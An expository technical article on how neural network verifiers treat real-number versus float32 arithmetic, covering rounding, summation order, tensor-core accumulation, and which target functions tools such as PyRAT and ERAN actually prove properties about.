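# Real-number and floating-point semantics as the target of neural network verification

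## Verifiers, real arithmetic and float32

A neural network verification tool takes a trained network and a required property, for instance that no small change to a given photograph changes the label the network assigns it. The tool tries to prove mathematically that the property holds for every input in a region. The region usually contains far more inputs than anyone could run through the network, so testing can check only a sample of them.

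A proof of this kind must be about a specific mathematical function, called the target. For most tools, the target is a function on the real numbers, where addition and multiplication are exact. The computers that run networks instead use floating-point numbers, most often in the 32-bit format float32, and round the result of almost every operation. The proof is therefore about a different function from the one the computer runs. On most inputs the two agree to several decimal places, and whether that is close enough depends on the network and the property.

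### The network as a function

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. Write $z_0 = x$ for the input, a list of numbers such as the pixel intensities of an image. Layer $\ell$ multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix of weights $W_\ell$, adds a vector of biases $b_\ell$, and applies a simple function $\varphi$ to each entry:

$$a_\ell = W_\ell z_{\ell-1} + b_\ell, \qquad z_\ell = \varphi(a_\ell).$$

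In a ReLU network, the hidden layers use the rectified linear unit, $\varphi(t) = \max(0, t)$, and the last layer usually applies no such function. Verification starts after training has fixed the weights and biases. Each hidden unit either passes its value on or outputs zero. As long as no unit switches between those two states, the network is an affine function of its input (a matrix product plus a constant), so $f$ consists of many affine pieces joined together.

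Each entry of $a_\ell$ is a long sum. For a 28-by-28-pixel image, each unit in the first layer adds 784 products and a bias. In real arithmetic, the order of these additions does not affect the total.

A classifier's final layer produces one score per class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score.

### Robustness and other properties

The property that researchers verify most often is local robustness. Fix an input $x^*$ and let $c$ be the class that the network predicts for it. The margin over a competing class $j$ is the score of $c$ minus the score of $j$:

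$$m_j(x) = f(x)_c - f(x)_j.$$

The network is robust at $x^*$ with radius $\varepsilon$ if every margin stays positive throughout the surrounding ball:

$$\forall x:\ \|x - x^*\| \le \varepsilon \ \Longrightarrow\ m_j(x) > 0 \ \text{ for every } j \ne c.$$

Papers differ in how they measure distance. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, use the largest change to any single pixel, while Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses Euclidean distance. Papers also differ in how they treat ties. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, write the condition with $\ge 0$, which counts a tie between two classes as safe. This choice makes little difference over the real numbers, but in floating point two slightly different scores can round to the same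 number. A margin that is negative in exact arithmetic can then come out as zero, so the weak inequality holds for the computed scores and fails for the exact ones. Below, robustness means the strict inequality, $> 0$.

Robustness is a special case of a more general form. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, write an input-output safety property as

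$$x \in \mathcal{D}_{in} \ \Longrightarrow\ f(x) \in \mathcal{D}_{out}.$$

For robustness, $\mathcal{D}_{in}$ is the ball around $x^*$ and $\mathcal{D}_{out}$ is the set of score vectors whose largest entry is $c$. For a network that steers a vehicle, $\mathcal{D}_{in}$ might be a range of sensor readings and $\mathcal{D}_{out}$ a range of permitted steering angles. The choice of arithmetic affects $\mathcal{D}_{in}$ as well as $f$. A ball of real vectors has infinitely many members, but a float32 program can receive only the finitely many whose entries are float32 numbers.

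### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is an algorithm that takes a network and a property and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". It is *sound* if it returns "true" only for true properties, and *complete* if it returns "true" for every true property. A *counterexample* is an input in $\mathcal{D}_{in}$ whose output falls outside $\mathcal{D}_{out}$. For robustness, this is an input within $\varepsilon$ of $x^*$ that the network classifies differently from $x^*$.

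Soundness and completeness are independent, and each is trivial to achieve alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound. A program that searches for counterexamples by trial and error, and returns "true" whenever it finds none, is complete by this definition, since a true property has no counterexamples. It is unsound because the search can miss counterexamples to a false property. Jia and Rinard use "complete" more strictly, for methods that either prove the property or produce a counterexample. MIPVerify, the complete verifier in their experiments, translates the network and the property into an optimisation problem and passes it to a commercial solver.

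Incomplete verifiers give up some true properties in exchange for speed. The check that Murray studies is a good example because it is so short. It uses a constant $L_j$ that bounds how much the margin over class $j$ can change per unit of distance, and it certifies $x^*$ if

$$m_j(x^*) > L_j\,\varepsilon \quad \text{for every } j \ne c.$$

If the inequality holds, no input in the ball can reduce the margin to zero, so the check is sound. But $L_j$ is usually an overestimate, so a robust input can fail the check.

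Both definitions use the word "true", and whether a property is true depends on the function it describes. A verifier that is sound for the real-valued network may be unsound for the float32 program with the same weights, so Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical from practical soundness.

### The binary32 format

Manino and colleagues note that float32 is the usual default number type in PyTorch and TensorFlow, two of the main machine learning libraries. IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic that dates from 1985 and was last revised in 2019, defines the format under the name binary32. The account here follows *Floating-point arithmetic*, a 2023 survey by Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues.

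A binary32 number has one sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 23 bits for the significand, which holds the number's digits. An ordinary ("normal") number has the value

$$\pm\, 1.f \times 2^{e}, \qquad -126 \le e \le 127,$$

where $f$ stands for the 23 stored bits. The leading 1 is always there and needs no storage, so the effective precision is 24 bits. The largest finite value is about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ and the smallest positive normal value is $2^{-126}$, about $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$. Between that value and zero lie the *subnormal* numbers. They have a leading 0 in place of the 1 and sit at equal intervals of $2^{-149}$, so they lose significant digits as they approach zero.

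The sum or product of two binary32 numbers usually needs more than 24 bits, so the machine has to round it. IEEE 754 requires *correct rounding* for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root, meaning that the machine must return the exact result rounded once. The same rule covers the fused multiply-add (FMA), which computes $ab + c$ with a single rounding at the end. By default the machine rounds to the nearest binary32 number. When the exact result lies halfway between two of them, it picks the one whose significand, read as an integer, is even. This tie rule avoids a steady drift in one direction over long sums.

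For functions such as the exponential, the IEEE 754 standard recommends correct rounding but does not require it, so two mathematical libraries can return different values for the same input. ReLU does not have this problem because it returns either its argument or zero, both of which are already binary32 numbers. All the rounding in a ReLU network therefore comes from the multiplications and additions.

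Results can also *overflow*. Under the default rounding, a result of magnitude $2^{128} - 2^{103}$ or more becomes plus or minus infinity. Operations with no sensible value, such as $\infty - \infty$, $0 \times \infty$ or $0/0$, return NaN ("not a number"), and arithmetic on a NaN gives another NaN. If one unit overflows and the next layer multiplies its output by a weight of zero, the result is a NaN. If a NaN reaches the scores, the comparison $m_j(x) > 0$ fails whatever the real-valued margin was. The real-valued network has no overflow or NaNs, so a proof about float32 execution must rule out overflow separately.

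### Spacing, rounding error and the order of a sum

Binary32 numbers are dense near zero and sparse far from it. The gap between neighbours doubles at each power of two:

| Range | Gap between neighbouring numbers |
|---|---|
| $1/2$ to $1$ | $2^{-24} \approx 0.00000006$ |
| $1$ to $2$ | $2^{-23} \approx 0.00000012$ |
| $2^{23}$ to $2^{24}$ | $1$ |
| $2^{24}$ to $2^{25}$ | $2$ |

From $2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$ upwards, float32 has no odd integers. The sum $2^{24} + 1$ lies halfway between the adjacent float32 values 16,777,216 and 16,777,218. The gap between them is 2, and as multiples of that gap they are $8{,}388{,}608 \times 2$ and $8{,}388{,}609 \times 2$. Ties round to the value with the even multiplier, so the machine returns $2^{24}$. A loop that adds 1 to 16,777,216 a thousand times therefore still returns 16,777,216.

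The table also gives the size of a rounding error. Rounding to nearest moves a number by at most half a gap, and in the normal range the gap around a number $t$ is at most $2^{-23}|t|$. The relative error of one operation is therefore at most $2^{-24}$. Numerical analysts write this as the *standard error model*. If $\mathrm{fl}$ denotes the computed result and $\circ$ is any of the four basic operations, then

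$$\mathrm{fl}(a \circ b) = (a \circ b)(1 + \delta), \qquad |\delta| \le u = 2^{-24} \approx 6 \times 10^{-8}.$$

The constant $u$ is the *unit roundoff*. The error $\delta$ depends on $a$ and $b$, but an analysis can generally use only the bound on it. Boldo and colleagues give a slightly sharper bound, $u/(1+u)$, which the sum $2^{24} + 1$ attains exactly. Losing the 1 gives a relative error of 1 in 16,777,217, the largest possible for a single addition.

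The model fails on overflow, because no small $\delta$ turns a finite number into infinity, and on multiplications or divisions whose results are too small for the normal range. For example, the exact product of $2^{-100}$ and $2^{-100}$ is $2^{-200}$, but the machine returns zero, a relative error of 100 per cent. The usual repair is to add an absolute error term of at most $2^{-150}$ to the formula for multiplication and division. Addition and subtraction don't need it, because a sum of two binary32 numbers is exact if it is in the subnormal range. Murray uses this repaired model and separately treats runtimes that replace subnormal results with zero, for which the absolute error is larger.

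A bound on each operation is not a bound on the whole computation. Take the numbers $2^{24}$, $1$ and $-2^{24}$ and add them in two different orders:

$$(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24} = 0, \qquad (2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1 = 1.$$

Every step here obeys the standard model. In the left-hand sum, the addition has a relative error just under $u$ and the subtraction is exact, but the result is 0 instead of 1. The addition's error of 1 is tiny compared with $2^{24}$, but the subtraction removes the $2^{24}$ and leaves the error. Double precision, a 64-bit format with a 53-bit significand, gives 1 in both orders, but the same problem occurs when $2^{53}$ replaces $2^{24}$.

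Floating-point addition is thus not associative, meaning that bracketing a sum differently can change its value. (It is still commutative, so $a + b$ and $b + a$ agree.) Cancellation between large terms can make the effect large, but the effect also occurs without it. In float32, $(2^{24} + 1) + 1$ gives $2^{24}$, while $2^{24} + (1 + 1)$ gives $2^{24} + 2$, a relative difference of about one part in eight million. For the unit that adds 784 products and a bias, the formula $W_\ell z_{\ell-1} + b_\ell$ therefore does not determine a float32 result, because IEEE 754 fixes the result of each addition but the software determines the order of the additions.

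### Rounding in the verifier and rounding in the network

Rounding can invalidate a verification result in two places, the first of which is the verifier's own computation. Most verifiers compute their bounds or solve their optimisation problems in floating point, and rounding errors there can make a verifier return "true" for a property that is false even of the real-valued network. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a small network for which roundoff inside the solver caused MIPVerify to report that no adversarial input existed, although one did.

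A verifier can handle rounding errors in its own calculations by computing with exact fractions or by using interval arithmetic, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up so that the exact value always lies between them. These techniques make verification somewhat slower or less precise.

Eliminating rounding errors in the verifier does not, on its own, account for rounding errors in the network's execution. Murray examined a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that has a machine-checked proof of correctness and does all its arithmetic in exact fractions. It makes no rounding errors, but its guarantee covers only a network that also runs in real arithmetic. Szász and colleagues make the same point about full-precision verification in general, noting that the proof is about a different object unless the deployed network also runs in full precision.

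Rounding in the network's execution makes the choice of verification target matter. Jia and Rinard observed that the robustness formula for their experiments does not define the network down to individual bits, and they treated five convolution routines available through PyTorch, two for CPUs and three for GPUs, as candidate definitions of the same layers.

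## Four functions a verifier could reason about

The five convolution routines that Jia and Rinard compared compute the same function in real arithmetic but can compute five different functions in floating point. Anyone proving a property of "the network" must therefore first specify which function they mean. It could be the real-valued network, its float32 execution in one stated order, its float32 execution in every possible order, or the output of one kernel, the library routine that carries out a layer on given hardware.

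### Definitions

The real-valued network $f$ takes the weights exactly as the model file stores them and does all arithmetic without rounding.

For the float32 targets, write $\oplus$ and $\otimes$ for float32 addition and multiplication, each of which rounds its result to nearest. A unit with $n-1$ inputs adds $n$ numbers, namely $n-1$ rounded products and a bias. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) defines an order for such a sum recursively: pick two of the $n$ numbers, replace them with their rounded sum, and repeat with the $n-1$ numbers that remain. Each sequence of picks is one order $o$. Two numbers have one order, and three numbers have three. If $\Sigma(\cdot\,; o)$ denotes the result of following $o$, the unit computes

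$$\hat a = \Sigma(w_1 \otimes z_1,\ \dots,\ w_{n-1} \otimes z_{n-1},\ b;\ o).$$

Once every unit has a fixed summation order, the network is a single function from float32 vectors to float32 vectors. This is the fixed-order float32 network, $f_o$. The simplest example adds the terms of every sum from left to right.

The any-order float32 network collects the results of all these functions:

$$F(x) = \{\, f_o(x) : o \text{ assigns an order to every unit} \,\}.$$

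The number of orders is finite but very large. *Revealing Floating-Point Accumulation Orders in Software/Hardware Implementations* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2024) counts the ways to bracket $n$ numbers in a fixed sequence, which grow roughly like $4^n / n^{3/2}$. For the 785 terms of a first-layer unit on a 28-by-28-pixel image, that gives about $10^{467}$ bracketings, even without rearranging the terms. Many of them give the same result, so $F(x)$ contains far fewer values than there are orders.

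The fourth target is whatever a particular machine returns. Szász and colleagues write the deployed network as $r(x; \theta, \mathcal{E})$, where $\theta$ is the weights and $\mathcal{E}$ is the deployment environment, meaning the number formats, the hardware, the software optimisations, the order of operations and any randomness in these. If the same input always produces the same output, $r$ is an ordinary function. Otherwise $r(x; \theta, \mathcal{E})$ is the set of all output vectors with nonzero probability. The definition ignores how likely each output is, so an output that appears once in a billion runs counts as much as the usual one.

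This notation also covers the two float32 targets. An environment that performs float32 operations in one order gives $f_o$, and one that allows every order gives $F$. A kernel corresponds to an installed environment, and it may produce results that no sequence of float32 additions and multiplications would produce.

With $r$ in place, Szász and colleagues state the deployed verification problem. They append a layer to the network so that its outputs are the margins. The task is then to prove

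$$\forall x \in D_{\varepsilon,p,\mathcal{E}}(x^*)\ \ \forall z \in r(x; \theta, \mathcal{E}):\quad z \ge 0,$$

where $D_{\varepsilon,p,\mathcal{E}}(x^*)$ contains the inputs that $\mathcal{E}$ can represent and that lie within $\varepsilon$ of $x^*$ in the chosen norm $p$, and $z \ge 0$ applies to every entry of $z$.

A verifier is *theoretically sound* if every property it accepts is true of $f$. It is *practically sound* if every property it accepts is true of every output in $r(x; \theta, \mathcal{E})$, for every $x$ in the region. Practical soundness therefore depends on the environment $\mathcal{E}$ and can differ between machines. Completeness for the deployed problem also depends on the environment. A trial-and-error search for counterexamples is complete for that problem, as Szász and colleagues point out, but only if it runs the deployed implementation.

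### One neuron under each target

Szász and colleagues built a neuron whose output depends on the precision of the machine that runs it. The neuron receives the constant input 1 on both connections, which have weights $2^{24}$ and $1$. Its bias is $-2^{24}$ and it applies no ReLU, so its output is the sum $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$. Suppose the required property is that the output is at least 0.5.

| Target | Computation | Output | Property |
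|---|---|---|---|
| Real-valued network | exact sum | 1 | true |
| Fixed-order float32, left to right | $(2^{24} \oplus 1) \oplus (-2^{24})$ | 0 | false |
| Fixed-order float32, large terms first | $(2^{24} \oplus (-2^{24})) \oplus 1$ | 1 | true |
| Any-order float32 | all three orders | $\{0, 1\}$ | false |
| Kernel that adds in double precision | left to right, 53-bit significand | 1 | true |

The third order, which the table does not list separately, adds $1$ and $-2^{24}$ first. Float32 can represent their sum, $-16{,}777{,}215$, and adding $2^{24}$ gives 1. Two of the three orders therefore agree with the real-valued network, but the any-order property is still false because it must hold for every member of the set.

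The neuron's output depends on when the library adds the bias, which a programmer might not think of as a difference in "order". The neuron returns 0 if the library sums the products and then adds the bias, and 1 if it starts the running total with the bias and then adds the products. The order of the products doesn't affect either result. Both methods are natural ways to write a layer.

The neuron also shows that neither kind of soundness implies the other. A verifier that accepts "at least 0.5" is right about $f$ but wrong about a machine that computes left to right in float32. The reverse is true if it accepts "at most 0.5". Szász and colleagues prove more generally that, for the bounding methods current verifiers use, soundness for $f$ does not imply soundness for the machine.

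The neuron is a contrived example because its weights are far larger than those of a typical trained network and cancel exactly. It shows that the four targets are logically different, but how much they differ for an ordinary network is an empirical question.

### Inputs, weights and ties

The choice of target changes the input region as well as the arithmetic inside the network. A float32 program receives only finitely many inputs, and computing the region's boundary can introduce rounding error. For a pixel with value 0.5 and a radius of 0.1, a program that computes the upper end of the range in float32 gets about 0.600000024, because 0.6 is not a float32 number and the nearest one lies above it. That value is inside the computed range but outside the real one. Szász and colleagues note that such rounding may depend on the verifier as well as on the environment. To avoid this complication,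 they define the region as the exact real ball restricted to representable points.

A network defined on paper can have any real weights, and Szász and colleagues allow for weights that the environment cannot represent. For example, a weight of 0.1 is stored in float32 as about 0.1000000015. This rounding is mostly not a problem for a network trained in float32, because its only weights are the stored ones, which the definition of $f$ above uses. It becomes a problem again if the kernel converts those weights to a shorter format before multiplying.

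The third difference concerns ties between classes. A tie satisfies $z \ge 0$, but a program that must return one label needs a rule for ties, such as taking the class with the lowest index, and that rule may pick the other class. If the program computes the margin by subtracting one already computed float32 score from another under IEEE 754 rules, the result is zero only when the scores are equal. On a machine that replaces subnormal results with zero (*flush-to-zero*), two unequal scores can also give a margin of zero. For example, $1.5 \times 2^{-126} - 2^{-126}$ equals $2^{-127}$, which is subnormal and so becomes zero.

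### Number formats and fused operations

Besides the order of the additions, the kernel determines which operations take place and in which formats.

Fused multiply-add (FMA) is the mildest example, because it conforms to IEEE 754. Let $a = 1 + 2^{-12}$, and consider $a \cdot a - (1 + 2^{-11})$ in float32. The exact square is $1 + 2^{-11} + 2^{-24}$, but float32 multiplication rounds away the last term, so separate operations give 0. An FMA rounds only after the subtraction, so it gives $2^{-24}$. Two machines that add in the same order can therefore get different results if only one uses FMA.

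Shorter formats make a larger difference. Graphics processors (GPUs) contain matrix-multiplication units, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores, and these accept several formats with fewer significant bits than float32. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, list their characteristics:

| Format | Significant bits | Smallest positive normal value | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
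| binary32 (float32) | 24 | $2^{-126}$ | about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ |
| TF32 | 11 | $2^{-126}$ | about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ |
| bfloat16 | 8 | $2^{-126}$ | about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ |
| binary16 (half precision) | 11 | $2^{-14}$ | 65,504 |

TF32 covers the same range as float32 with less than half the significant bits. Rounding a number to TF32 can cause a relative error of about $2^{-11}$, about 8,000 times the unit roundoff of float32. The weight 0.1 becomes about 0.09998. Even if a network's weights and outputs are all float32 numbers, its intermediate computations may use TF32, and an analysis that assumes float32 products would then underestimate the rounding error.

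Conversion to TF32 or bfloat16 leaves the weights and bias of the three-term neuron unchanged, since both formats represent $2^{24}$ and $1$ exactly. In binary16, the weight $2^{24}$ overflows to infinity and the bias to minus infinity. Their sum is NaN, so the comparison with 0.5 fails.

### How tensor cores add

A tensor core multiplies two small matrices and adds a third, $D = AB + C$, so each entry of $D$ is a sum of products plus one entry of $C$. Xie and colleagues describe how the unit computes this sum for 16-bit inputs, a procedure that earlier experiments had revealed. The unit computes each product exactly and adds the terms in groups rather than two at a time. Within each group, it shifts the significands to line up with the term that has the largest exponent and cuts off the bits beyond a fixed width. It then adds the shifted significands as if they were integers and converts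 the total to the output format. The order of the terms within a group has no effect.

This procedure does not follow IEEE 754, which would require normalising and rounding the result of every addition. Khattak and Mikaitis attribute the choice to the extra circuitry this would need, which may not be worthwhile for AI workloads that tolerate rounding errors.

The group size and the width differ between hardware generations. Xie and colleagues found that half-precision matrix multiplication in PyTorch sums 5 terms at a time on NVIDIA's V100, 9 on the later A100 and 17 on the still later H100. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) summarises earlier experiments indicating accumulator widths of 24, 25 and 26 bits for these GPUs, respectively.

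One extra bit can change the neuron's output. The term $2^{24}$ can be formed as $4096 \times 4096$, since half precision can represent 4,096 but not $2^{24}$. The three terms then fit into a single group on all three GPUs. With 24 bits aligned to $2^{24}$, the last bit represents 2, so the unit cuts off the 1 and the total is 0. With 25 bits, the last bit represents 1, so the unit keeps the 1 and the total is 1. If the published widths are right, the property "at least 0.5" is false on a V100 and true on an A100 and an H100, for the same numbers and regardless of their order within the group.

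A tensor core can also return a value outside the any-order set $F(x)$. When float32 adds $2^{23}$ and $0.75$, it rounds the exact sum up to $2^{23} + 1$. Order makes no difference with two numbers, so $F(x)$ contains only that value. A V100 cuts off the 0.75 before adding and returns $2^{23}$. A proof about every float32 order would therefore not cover the V100, even though $F$ looks like the most cautious float32 target.

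Verifying the kernel itself requires an exact description of such behaviour, which the manufacturer does not publish. Valpey, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication*, quote NVIDIA's documentation for PTX, its hardware-independent instruction set: "The accumulation order, rounding, and handling of subnormal inputs is unspecified." They wrote logical formulas for the plausible designs and used an automated theorem prover to search for inputs on which two designs would disagree. Running those inputs on real GPUs showed which design was correct. This produced a formal model of the Volta, Turing and Ampere generations of tensor cores that other tools can use.

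Valpey and colleagues' model corrected an earlier finding that tensor cores round towards zero when they accumulate. They found that the units instead cut off the shifted bits of the smaller term before adding. Under IEEE 754, adding $2^{24}$ and $-1$ with rounding towards zero must give 16,777,215, because that number is representable. Truncating first loses the 1 and gives 16,777,216. They also found that a change of hardware can silently change the arithmetic, since one PTX instruction that ran on tensor cores in the older GPUs becomes a sequence of ordinary FMAs on Ampere.

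Khattak and Mikaitis covered more hardware, with software models of eleven NVIDIA GPUs. They built each model from targeted test inputs, compared it with the real GPU on about ten million random inputs, and corrected it until their outputs matched bit for bit. They argue that earlier descriptions relied on targeted tests alone and remained inaccurate. Their comparison can still miss a rare case, since sixteen pairs of 8-bit numbers allow about $10^{77}$ different inputs. *Hawkeye* (2026) reconstructs the half-precision pipeline of Ampere tensor cores, and *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* extends the models of Khattak and Mikaitis to AMD hardware. For now, a proof about a tensor-core kernel depends on a model that researchers inferred from tests. This is a weaker basis than a published standard, but the model does describe the hardware that runs the kernel.

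### Summation order in libraries

According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), software can chain tensor-core instructions in any order but cannot change the order of additions inside one. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the order for a matrix multiplication on tensor cores depends on how many products each instruction adds, not on the block sizes that programmers tune for speed. On the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units, several parallel lanes each build up a partial sum through a chain of FMAs, and the lanes then combine their totals in pairs.

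Libraries rarely document these orders. Xie and colleagues wrote a tool, FPRev, that recovers them from outputs alone, using the same effect as the three-term neuron. To test a routine that sums $n$ numbers, FPRev gives it $M$, $-M$, and $n-2$ ones, where $M$ is huge ($2^{127}$ for float32). Any 1 that the routine adds to $M$ or $-M$ before these two cancel is lost, so the output $s$ is the number of ones that join the total afterwards. The smallest bracket that contains both $M$ and $-M$ therefore holds $n - s$ of the numbers. By moving $M$ and $-M$ to other positions, FPRev reconstructs the whole expression tree. For 16 numbers this takes less than a hundredth of a second, while trying every bracketing can take more than a day.

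Tests with FPRev on three CPUs showed that the plain summation function in NumPy, a Python library for numerical computing, used the same order on all of them. For 8 to 128 numbers, it keeps eight running totals and combines these in pairs at the end. NumPy's matrix-vector multiplication varied between CPUs. For an 8-by-8 matrix, two of them kept two running totals per output, and the third, which had more cores, added from left to right. PyTorch's order was likewise the same across GPUs for plain sums but differed for matrix products. These differences complicate verification because neural network layers consist mostly of matrix products.

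FPRev assumes that an implementation always adds a given number of terms in the same order. Atomic addition breaks this assumption because parallel threads add their partial results to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Xie and colleagues found no popular library that sums this way, while *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* reports that some GPU kernels do. Both may be right, since a library contains many kernels and the FPRev experiments covered only a few operations.

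Batch size, the number of inputs processed together, can also affect the order. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* explains that a library picks its kernel based on the library version and the arrays' data types and shapes, which include the batch size. Szász and colleagues changed the behaviour of one of their test networks on a single machine just by raising the batch size from 1 to 10. An image's scores can therefore depend on how many other images are processed with it. Some kernels use an order that does not depend on batch size, but *CertiSum* (2026) points out that two implementations can still disagree if they fix different orders.

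### Convolution algorithms and measured deviations

A convolution kernel may not multiply the same numbers as the direct method, which multiplies each filter weight by an input value and adds the products. Winograd convolution transforms the inputs and filters to reduce the number of multiplications, then transforms the result back. Methods based on the fast Fourier transform (FFT) multiply in the frequency domain. Both approaches give the same result as the direct method in real arithmetic. In floating point, their transformations add rounding errors that no reordering of the original products reproduces. The output of a Winograd or FFT kernel can therefore lie outside $F(x)$ even when every operation is correctly performed in float32.

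Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, measured how much of this variation occurs in practice. They ran trained image classifiers in TensorFlow on 75 hardware configurations, 64 with CPUs and 11 with GPUs, and compared the final vectors of class probabilities bit by bit. For a fixed model and input, they found up to 26 different vectors. Depending on the model, the CPUs produced 3 to 16 different vectors and the GPUs 8 to 10. No two GPUs shared an output, so the output alone identified the GPU.

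On CPUs, the main cause of differing outputs was the width of the instructions that apply one operation to several numbers at once, because wider instructions keep more running totals. The number of cores also mattered. With two cores, nine types of CPU fell into five groups, with identical outputs within each group. With 16 or more cores, they fell into three. Schlögl and colleagues explain that each core's share of the work becomes too small for the widest instructions, so newer processors fall back on the same narrower ones.

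GPU outputs varied for a different reason. Just before the first inference, TensorFlow timed the available convolution algorithms on random data and kept the fastest one for each layer, which is called *autotuning*. It timed each algorithm only once, so other activity on the machine could change which one it chose. In 33 runs of the same model and input on one NVIDIA P100, Schlögl and colleagues recorded six different sequences of algorithms and four different outputs. Across all their GPU experiments, 39 of 99 outputs varied between runs, while CPU outputs never did. The researchers ruled out races between threads as a cause. On such a GPU, $r(x; \theta, \mathcal{E})$ was a set with several members even though each algorithm was deterministic.

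These figures come from TensorFlow 2.5.0, and current software will give different ones. The more important finding for verification is probably that the deviations seldom changed the predicted class for natural inputs and did not show up in test accuracy. But a verifier's claim covers every input in a region, including unusual ones, and the same group had shown in earlier work that a deliberate search can find inputs whose predicted class depends on the hardware.

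### What existing tools claim

Few verifiers have as clearly stated a target as PyRAT, which the French research organisation CEA has developed since 2019 and which came second in the 2024 edition of VNN-Comp, the annual competition for such tools. In *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025) define the network's operations by "a semantics based on real numbers". Because PyRAT runs in floating point, it rounds its bounds outwards, as in interval arithmetic. This makes PyRAT theoretically sound, which is all they claim. The sound mode runs only on CPUs, and users can switch it off for speed. A "true" result from the faster mode is not protected against PyRAT's own rounding errors.

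Other tools handle rounding less strictly. α,β-CROWN won VNN-Comp every year from 2021 to 2024. According to Szász and colleagues, its implementation ignores all numerical errors in its own bound calculations. MN-BaB, another verifier they tested, adds a small constant in certain places. The soundness proofs for these methods assume exact arithmetic, so they don't cover the programs that implement them.

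The phrase "sound under floating-point arithmetic" is harder to interpret because people use it for different targets. In its weakest meaning, which fits PyRAT's sound mode, the verifier computes in floating point and still bounds the real-valued network correctly.

ERAN, a framework that includes the verifiers DeepPoly and DeepZ, rounds outwards and also widens the result by an error term each time it adds two intervals. The error term depends on the precision of the deployed network, so ERAN can compute in double precision and still cover the rounding errors of a float32 deployment. But the intervals are certain to contain the float32 result only if the deployed network adds terms in the same order as ERAN. The method therefore justifies a fixed-order float32 network as its target. Szász and colleagues report that ERAN's manual also claims soundness for environments where the order varies,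 and they show that this claim does not hold in general.

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses the same word, "sound", for rounding-error bounds that hold for any order of summation. TAO is a protocol for checking that a cloud provider really ran the model a customer paid for. It does not prove robustness, but it faces the same problem, since an honest provider's output may differ slightly from the customer's own calculation. TAO computes a worst-case rounding error for each operation in the network. It assumes that libraries may reorder sums but must follow IEEE 754 with rounding to nearest, so the bounds have to cover every float32 order. This makes them loose. For transformer models, typical differences between GPUs were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the bounds. The assumption also excludes the tensor-core arithmetic described above. On a V100, the sum of $2^{23}$ and $0.75$ has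 an error of 0.75, while rounding to nearest allows an error of at most 0.5.

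## Properties whose truth depends on the arithmetic

An error bound such as TAO's helps when a property allows some error, but many properties must hold exactly. A single rounding in float32 can make a sum depend on the order of its terms, or make a function decrease even though it never does over the real numbers. Conversely, a property that fails over the reals can hold for every input that a float32 program can receive.

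### A network that is zero at one third

Consider a network with one input and two hidden units:

$$g(x) = \mathrm{relu}(3x - 1) + \mathrm{relu}(1 - 3x).$$

In real arithmetic this equals $|3x - 1|$. Suppose the required property is $g(x) > 0$ for every $x$ in $[0, 1]$. The weights are small, unlike those of the three-term neuron. Each hidden unit adds only two numbers, so summation order does not affect the result, and the fixed-order and any-order float32 networks are the same function.

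Over the reals the property is false, because $g(1/3) = 0$. But a float32 program cannot receive $1/3$ as input, because the float32 numbers between $1/4$ and $1/2$ are the multiples $k \cdot 2^{-25}$, and $3k = 2^{25}$ has no integer solution. If the program did exact arithmetic on float32 inputs, the property would be true.

Rounding the product makes the property false again. The float32 number nearest to $1/3$ is $\hat{x} = 11{,}184{,}811 \times 2^{-25}$, about 0.33333334, and $3\hat{x} = 1 + 2^{-25}$. The gap between float32 numbers just above 1 is $2^{-23}$, so the product rounds to 1 and both hidden units return 0. A fused multiply-add (FMA) rounds only after subtracting the 1. The exact difference, $2^{-25}$, is a float32 number, so $g(\hat{x}) = 2^{-25}$ and the property is true. A compiler setting that allows or forbids FMAs can therefore determine whether the property holds.

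With separate rounding, $\hat{x}$ is the only violation among the 1,065,353,217 float32 numbers in $[0, 1]$. A million tests drawn uniformly at random from those numbers would have less than a one in a thousand chance of including it. Higher precision helps only if the inputs stay in float32. A program that computes in double precision on float32 inputs gets $3x$ exactly, so the property holds. With double-precision inputs, the number nearest to $1/3$ gives an exact product of $1 - 2^{-54}$, a tie that rounds to 1, so $g$ is zero again.

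Small changes to the interval produce the remaining combinations:

| Interval | Real-valued network | Exact arithmetic on float32 inputs | Float32, separate rounding | Float32 with FMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $[0, 1]$ | false | true | false | true |
| $[\hat{x}, 1]$ | true | true | false | true |
| $[0, 1/3]$ | false | true | true | true |

The second row excludes $1/3$ but keeps $\hat{x}$, so the property is true over the reals and false in float32 with separate rounding. The third row does the reverse. Truth in either arithmetic therefore does not imply truth in the other, even when the network and the way of rounding are fixed.

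One way to avoid confusion is to specify the arithmetic in the theorem statement. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) does this inside the proof assistant Lean. It represents a network as a graph $G$ of operations and defines its meaning separately over the reals, written $[\![G]\!]_{\mathbb{R}}$, and in float32, written $[\![G]\!]_{\texttt{Float32}}$. The notation then shows which arithmetic a theorem is about.

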